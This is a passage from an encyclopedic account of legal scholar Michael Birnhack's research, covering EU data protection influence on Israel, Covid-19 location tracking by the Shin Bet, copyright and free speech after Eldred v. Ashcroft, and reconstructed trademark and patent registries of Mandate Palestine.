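As part of the same project, the two wrote with Shiran German about how primary school pupils come to accept or resist cameras (2018). Two further articles from the project, published in 2019 and 2021, deal with teachers, whom school cameras also monitor at work.

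### The Brussels effect and data protection officers

Birnhack argued in 2008 that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was the engine of a global data protection regime, a process he called "soft legal globalization" in lectures that year. The EU could not order other countries to change their laws, but its adequacy procedure gave them a reason to do so, because their companies wanted European data. Four years later, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the usual term for the EU's wider influence on foreign rules, the "Brussels effect". She distinguished between foreign companies that adopt EU standards because a single standard is cheaper and foreign governments that write those standards into law.

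Israel's experience supports the 2008 claim but also shows its limits. In 2023 the Knesset approved special regulations for data arriving from the European Economic Area to keep the country's adequacy status, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute. European pressure therefore changed Israeli law, but the regulations began with data from Europe, and the general reform of people's rights had to wait.

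Birnhack and Guy Mundlak, a labour law scholar at Tel Aviv University, then studied the Israelis who do privacy work inside organisations. Their article, *The Brussels Effect(s) and the Rise of a Privacy Profession* (2025), grew out of a project on data protection officers that, according to Birnhack's curriculum vitae, ran from 2020 to 2022. Israeli law did not yet require such officers, but the GDPR required many organisations to appoint one, and it applied to Israeli companies that offered goods or services to people in the EU.

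Birnhack's 2008 article focused on legislators, who change a statute to satisfy the European Commission. In the later article, EU law also reaches Israel through a new occupation, the data protection officer. An officer trained in the GDPR can bring its methods into a company before the Knesset acts, and can take them to the next employer. Israel's later decision to make the post compulsory then looks partly like recognition of an existing profession.

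Israel's close commercial ties with Europe and large technology sector make it hard to generalise from. Birnhack's training course for data protection officers began in the same year as the research, which gave him close knowledge of the profession but also a stake in its success. A title and a certificate do not prove that officers can change what their employers do, and the developer interviews suggest that this depends on how much authority management gives them.

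### Digital remains

From 2018 to 2021 Birnhack and the media scholar Tal Morse ran a project on digital remains. For *The Posthumous Privacy Paradox* (2022), they surveyed Israeli internet users and compared what people wanted to happen to their data after death with what they had done about it. The "privacy paradox" is the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour, and the study applied the idea to privacy after death. For example, someone may want private messages to stay private but never choose who can open the account. A survey can measure this gap, but not whether it comes from indifference, ignorance of the settings or reluctance to think about death. The cause matters for the law because, if users have simply not got round to choosing, their inaction is weak evidence of their wishes. Birnhack and Morse also wrote a 164-page policy report for the Israel Internet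 Association (2018) and an article on whether to treat digital remains as property or as a matter of privacy (2022). Israel passed a statute on access to a dead person's digital content in 2024, and they published a commentary on it that July.

### State surveillance

Birnhack's work on state surveillance relies mainly on legal case studies. A case study can examine one measure in detail, including its legal basis, safeguards and alternatives, but it cannot show how typical that measure is.

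*The Invisible Handshake* (2003), by Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, examined how governments returned to the internet after leaving much of it to private companies. The title plays on Adam Smith's invisible hand. Internet companies hold records of what their users do, so a government that wins their cooperation need not build its own surveillance system. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren presented the work in 2004 in connection with the fight against online terrorism. They used the phrase again in 2011, in a piece on the pursuit of WikiLeaks, and in July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance. The phrase describes voluntary help better than cases in which a court or statute compels a company to hand over data. The company may then be unwilling, and the main question is whether the law is justified.

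Israel's response to Covid-19 relied on this kind of compulsory arrangement. Phone companies already had to give communications data to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, for its security work. In March 2020 the government adopted emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet search location data for people who had been near a confirmed patient. The Health Ministry then sent those people text messages telling them to isolate.

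The government had a serious public health case. People could spread the virus before they felt ill, so speed mattered. Human contact tracers relied on patients' memories, and patients could not name the strangers on a bus. A voluntary app worked only for people who installed it, whereas almost every adult carried a phone, and the Shin Bet could start at once. Supporters could also argue that isolating the right people quickly harmed liberty less than locking down everyone.

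Opponents objected to using a secret counter-terrorism system on the whole population. Phone location is also imprecise. It may place two people together when a wall separates them, and anyone ordered to isolate by mistake had to stay at home until someone corrected the order. The government's case therefore depended on how many infections the tracking prevented that ordinary tracing would have missed, and on how many people it isolated needlessly.

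In 2020 Birnhack testified about the tracking. On 15 July he, the information scholar Karine Nahon and the lawyer Haim Ravia published an article in the newspaper *Haaretz* with the English title "It's Time to Replace Shin Bet Tracking". The Hebrew title called for a civilian alternative, so they were not asking the state to give up contact tracing. That year Birnhack and Mickey Zar, whose doctorate he had supervised, also wrote a 109-page set of legal principles for designing contact-tracing technology. A civilian system could, for instance, keep location data on the user's own phone and send out only a list of places patients had visited. It would still need enough willing users, which was the strongest argument for the compulsory system.

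The tracking was also hard to end. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue it without a statute, and the Knesset passed one that summer. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking mainly to patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers. The government briefly revived it in late 2021 for the Omicron variant, and Birnhack responded with a commentary titled, in Hebrew, "The Time of the Virus and the Time of the Law". He developed the theme of time in *The Temporal Dimension of Surveillance* (2023). The tracking shows why time matters to privacy, because it covered movements people had made before anyone suspected an infection, and a power introduced for one emergency remained available for the next.

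Birnhack has written on other state measures, including airport body scanners (2013, with Yofi Tirosh) and police use of spyware (2022). In March 2026 he listed a Hebrew article, *Demonstrations as Surveillance*, as forthcoming in the *Tel Aviv University Law Review*. Its Hebrew title describes a demonstration as an arena of surveillance. Protesters in public cannot expect to go unseen, but cameras with facial recognition or records of the phones present can be used to identify them by name.

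## Copyright, free speech and the legal history of Mandate Palestine

Birnhack's first major subject was copyright. The title of his doctoral dissertation, *The Denied Conflict Between Copyright Law and the First Amendment* (2000), sums up his argument that copyright restricts speech and that American courts refuse to admit it. He went on to develop this argument in articles.

### Copyright as a limit on speech

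The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Yet under copyright law, which Congress also makes, one person can ask a court to stop another from publishing certain words, pictures or music. Yen (2003), in *Eldred, the First Amendment, and Aggressive Copyright Claims*, describes this as a burden on the ways people can speak. He mentions a letter in which George W. Bush's presidential campaign told Zack Exley, who ran a website parodying Bush, that his behaviour was "far outside" fair use. Such a letter can silence someone who cannot afford a lawyer, even if its legal claim is weak.

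American courts usually reply that copyright law's own limits protect speech. Copyright covers an author's expression but not ideas or facts, and fair use allows some copying for purposes such as criticism, news and teaching. The Supreme Court relied on these limits in 1985, when it ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had obtained Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed passages about his pardon of Richard Nixon. The magazine could report what Ford revealed, but it could not copy his words before the memoirs were published. The Court also called copyright "the engine of free expression" because it helps authors earn a living.

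In *Copyright Law and Free Speech After Eldred v. Ashcroft*, Birnhack (2003) studied more than thirty cases on the supposed conflict between copyright and free speech, and found that the courts were not all rejecting the same version of it. One version is internal to copyright law. Copyright is meant to encourage speech, so a rule that suppresses more speech than it encourages fails by copyright's own standard, and a judge can respond by reading fair use more generously. The other is external, between copyright law and the First Amendment as a separate and higher law. To resolve it, a judge would have to test a copyright statute like any other statute that restricts speech. Fair use may answer the internal objection, but it does not explain why copyright should escape that test.

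### Eldred v. Ashcroft

In 1998 Congress added twenty years to the copyright term for new and existing works, including those of dead authors, whom a longer term could not encourage to write more. For an individual author, copyright now lasts until 70 years after death, as FindLaw's *How Much Can the Government Revise Copyright* explains. A book published in 1923, which would have become free for anyone to copy in 1999, stayed under copyright until 2019. Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online for free, and several others challenged the extension. They argued that it broke the constitutional rule that copyright last only for "limited Times" and restricted speech without sufficient reason.

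The Supreme Court upheld the extension in January 2003 by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg inferred that the framers thought copyright and free speech compatible, because they had adopted the copyright clause and the First Amendment close together. She reasoned that copyright law already protects speech by allowing fair use and leaving ideas free to use, and that the First Amendment gives people less protection when they want to make other people's speeches. She thought the court of appeals went too far in calling copyright "categorically immune" from First Amendment challenges, but wrote that courts did not need to apply further First Amendment scrutiny where Congress had not altered "the traditional contours of copyright protection".

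Ginsburg's safeguards did little to help Eldred. Anyone could already summarise a novel from 1923 or quote from it, but he wanted to publish all of it, which fair use rarely permits. The main question is therefore whether republishing someone else's complete work deserves strong constitutional protection. Defenders of the ruling can argue that Eldred remained free to express any opinion about the book. But singers and anthologists also speak largely through other people's words.

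Birnhack placed the decision in a long line of denials, but saw the case as new because it was the first in 213 years to challenge a copyright statute itself, rather than its application in a particular dispute. The phrase about traditional contours also implied that courts might examine a law that departed from them. An obvious candidate was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts breaking the digital locks on a work and so can prevent copying that fair use would allow.

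The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin was more pessimistic. In *Mickey in Chains, Part II* (2003), he wrote that the Court had in effect insulated "a whole host of copyright expansions" from First Amendment scrutiny. Later decisions mostly supported his view. A federal appeals court did allow such scrutiny in 2007, when it held that Congress had altered the traditional contours of copyright by restoring protection to foreign works that were already free to use. But the Supreme Court upheld that law in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), which Netanel examines in *First Amendment Constraints on Copyright After Golan v. Holder* (2013). The Court identified the traditional contours with fair use and the rule that copyright does not protect ideas, which left little of the potential that Birnhack had seen. His objection to the reasoning still stands, since the Court again used copyright's internal limits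 to answer an external challenge.

Birnhack also compared American law with British and European law on the same question and wrote a chapter on freedom of speech for *Nimmer on Copyright* (2007), a leading American treatise.

### Copyright and international trade

The American debate presupposes strong constitutional protection for speech. In *Global Copyright, Local Speech*, Birnhack (2006) asked what happens when copyright law reaches countries without such a tradition. Trade agreements, above all the 1994 TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, require members of the World Trade Organization to protect copyright. He argued that the richer countries of the North gain from this trade, while people in the South lose freedom because they have less access to information and less scope to use it in their own speech.

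TRIPS includes one of the two American safeguards, the rule that copyright does not extend to ideas. But it does not oblige countries to adopt fair use, and it limits the exceptions they may create. A government can therefore comply fully while giving critics and teachers very little room, so the effect on free speech depends partly on each country's legislators. Israel, for example, adopted an open-ended fair use rule in its Copyright Act of 2007. Birnhack and the copyright scholar Guy Pessach edited a collection of essays on the Act.

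Other articles by Birnhack concern who owns a work. One examines the dispute over Bratz dolls, whose designer had worked for the rival toymaker Mattel. Another, subtitled "Who Is an Author?", is about the Dead Sea Scrolls. In 2000 Israel's Supreme Court held that a scholar, Elisha Qimron, owned copyright in his reconstruction of an ancient text from fragments. Birnhack also translated the judgment into English.

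### Colonial Copyright

Britain had spread copyright law through its empire long before TRIPS. In *Colonial Copyright* (2012), Birnhack argues that Britain enacted copyright for its colonies with only its own interests in mind. He tells the story from the perspective of the people who received the law. His main case is Mandate Palestine, which Britain ruled from 1917 to 1948.

The book's general model combines the legal transplant, which is a law moved from one society to another; colonial rule, which explains who had the power to move it; and the assumptions built into copyright, especially about what an author is. A transplanted law can fail even if it is valid, because local people may have no use for it or may already solve the same problems in another way.

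Norman Bentwich, the first attorney general of the British government in Palestine, quickly drafted a Copyright Ordinance in 1920. He was a British Zionist (a supporter of a Jewish national home in Palestine) and the son of a well-known intellectual property lawyer. Britain extended its imperial Copyright Act of 1911 to Palestine in 1924.

Hebrew writers found little use for English copyright law. According to Birnhack's article *Hebrew Authors and English Copyright Law in Mandate Palestine* (2011), they cared about relations with publishers, credit for their work, its integrity and dealings abroad, and settled these matters through contracts and social norms rather than the statute. This is what one would expect in a small literary community, where a publisher who cheated one author would soon have to deal with that author's friends.

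Contracts and reputation work less well between strangers. A composer in London had no contract with a café owner in Tel Aviv and no way to shame him, so the statute mattered more for performances and radio. The book covers both, along with publishing and journalism. Use of the law also differed between Jews and Arabs, as Law for Palestine's *A New Study on Colonial Copyright and Intellectual Property in Mandate Palestine* notes in its summary. Israel kept the transplanted 1911 Act, with amendments, until its own 2007 statute replaced it.

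Legal History Blog's *Birnhack's Colonial Copyright* (2012) reproduces an endorsement by Lionel Bently, a Cambridge historian of intellectual property, who called the book a "wonderfully-researched and legally-sophisticated account" and praised it for moving the history of copyright away from Britain, Europe and the United States. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, though at least seven journals also reviewed this one. The book's general model is harder to accept than its history, because the model rests mainly on one unusual territory. Britain held Palestine under a League of Nations mandate and had promised to support a Jewish national home there. Many of the Jewish immigrants came from European countries with their own copyright laws. A study of a colony without such a population might find a very different reception of copyright law.

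### Rebuilding the trademark registry

Birnhack turned next to trademarks, the names and signs that identify a product's maker. Britain's trademark law for Palestine took effect in January 1922. Traders could use a mark without registering it, but registration made it easier to stop imitators. The original registry had disappeared by the time Birnhack looked for it. The Israeli trademark office could supply only the 1,618 marks that had remained valid after 1948.

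The British had published trademark applications in their official newspaper, the *Official Gazette*, later the *Palestine Gazette*, so that others could object. In *Reconstructing the Trademark Registry of Mandate Palestine*, Birnhack (2023) describes how research assistants read 311 issues page by page, recording each applicant, address, date and class of goods and describing the mark. He acknowledges that it was a mistake to photocopy pages instead of having them digitised first, and to pass over details at the start that his team later had to go back for.

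At first the British numbered trademark applications separately within each of fifty classes of goods, so thirty different applications were number 1. They changed to a single sequence in 1924 and renumbered 592 applications in 1928. A historian who sorted the early marks by number would therefore get the order wrong. But gaps in the sequence revealed applications that the Gazette had never printed.

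*Mandate Palestine's Reconstructed Trademark Registry (1917-1948)* (Birnhack, 2023), the university's page for the registry, reports 9,823 applications. The team recovered 7,904 of them, including 596 that the Israeli office finished processing after independence. The other 1,919, about a fifth, were discontinued, and almost nothing is known about them. The table omits 45 early marks with too little information.

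| Applicant's origin | Trademark applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,404 | 31% |
| United States | 1,319 | 17% |
| Rest of Europe, except Germany | 1,247 | 16% |
| Palestine, Jewish | 1,243 | 16% |
| Germany | 948 | 12% |
| Palestine, Arab | 261 | 3% |
| Middle East | 165 | 2% |
| Palestine, other | 151 | 2% |
| Other countries | 121 | 2% |

Foreign companies were the main users, with British ones well ahead. Birnhack warns that the missing applications could change the balance between Jewish and Arab applicants, but they are unlikely to reverse it. If local people filed the same share of the missing applications as of the recovered ones, they filed about 400 of them. Even if Arab traders filed all 400, Jewish applications would still outnumber Arab ones by almost two to one.

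### Nationality and commerce

*Colonial Trademark* (2021), Birnhack's main study of trademarks in Mandate Palestine, used a set of 7,263 marks. He found that Jewish traders took up the British trademark system within a few years, while Arab traders used it much less. In 1931 there was one Jewish-owned mark for every 6,250 Jews and one Arab-owned mark for roughly every 170,000 Arabs.

He then examined 881 local marks that contained pictures. Jewish businesses often used Zionist symbols such as flags, maps, biblical scenes and the *halutz*, the pioneer who worked the land. Pioneers lived frugally and made poor customers, but businesses still used their image. One importer put a woman pioneer with a hoe on tins of Portuguese sardines, although the Zionist movement was urging Jews to buy local goods. Arab-owned marks showed camels, horsemen and crescents, but seldom anything plainly national,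 with one exception being a cigarette company's map of Palestine.

Birnhack takes these differences as partial support for the view that Jews and Arabs had largely separate economies. Some of the evidence is slightly circular. He reports that Arab-owned marks never used Hebrew, but when an applicant's name and address were inconclusive, he treated Hebrew on the mark as a sign that the applicant was not Arab. Most names were clear, so this affects only a minority of cases.

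The low number of Arab marks is also hard to interpret. Arab traders may have distrusted a foreign government, but they may also have had no need for marks because they sold to neighbours who knew them, or they may have found the cost and language a barrier. Almost all trademark agents were Jewish. Birnhack thinks all these explanations played a part. The registry cannot show how much each mattered, because traders who did not register left no record of why.

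Much of the citrus trade took place outside the trademark registry. Birnhack found about 100 registered marks for citrus, then learned from archives, newspapers, memoirs and interviews that growers also used many unregistered names, called *markas*. Growers registered marks for their best oranges and gave the worst a new name every season so that a bad reputation would not follow them.

Trademark registrations can also rise for reasons other than growing trade. They reached their pre-war peak in 1935 during an economic boom, but customs officials had announced stricter action against forged goods, especially where the genuine mark was registered. The tobacco figures are easier to explain. Applications surged in 1922, just after Britain ended a private company's monopoly, then fell as the government regulated the industry and foreign companies bought local ones. Birnhack needed other sources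 to establish this, including a file in the Israel State Archive on the former monopoly's demand for compensation.

### Bias in digitised newspapers

Birnhack collected the text of each application from the Gazette by hand, but he also wanted searchable pictures. In *Temporal Bias in Historical Newspaper Digitisation*, Toch, Ifrah and Birnhack (2026) tested software that finds each trademark image on a scanned page and matches it to the right record. This was difficult because a picture could appear above its notice, below it or on another page.

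The software matched 86.6% of the 7,263 marks but did worse on older issues. Using logistic regression, the researchers estimated that the chance of a match rose by 0.38 percentage points with each later year, or about ten points over the 26 years. They attribute the poorer results for the 1920s to decaying paper and bad scans rather than to changes in layout.

Middle Eastern images such as camels were the most common on Jewish-owned trademarks until the early 1930s, after which Zionist images such as pioneers became more frequent. A historian who relied on the automatically matched pictures would therefore miss more of the early camels than of the later pioneers. The yearly totals are more reliable because people, not software, extracted them. Toch and colleagues recommend measuring the bias and weighting results by period. They tested only one newspaper, so the size of the bias may differ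 elsewhere.

### Patents

Part of Mandate Palestine's original patent registry survived. *Mandate Palestine's Reconstructed Patent Registry (1924-1948)* (Birnhack, 2025) describes how the team combined a dataset from the Israeli patent office, more than 3,000 patent files and the notices in the Gazette. The British received 4,395 applications, and the registry covers 3,557 of them. At least 3,150 of these became patents. The team added its own classification by nationality, gender and field of invention, and counted 62 women among more than 2,200 applicants.

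Britain introduced the patent system, but about half of the recovered patent applications, 1,793, had at least one applicant with an address in Palestine, compared with about a fifth of the trademarks. Like the trademark records, the patent records cover only people who applied, so they cannot show how many inventors kept a method secret. They also cannot show whether a patented machine ever reached a factory.

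In March 2026 Birnhack listed *Colonial Patents*, the first historical study of patent law in Mandate Palestine, as forthcoming in the *Journal of Legal History*. Its abstract, posted in Legal History Blog's *Birnhack on Patents in Mandate Palestine* (2026), describes a hybrid policy in which Britain rejected a single patent system for the whole empire but gave British patents a preferential procedure. This preference seems to have had limited appeal. The registry records 272 patents that came through the British route, but British applicants filed another 175 applications through the ordinary international route.
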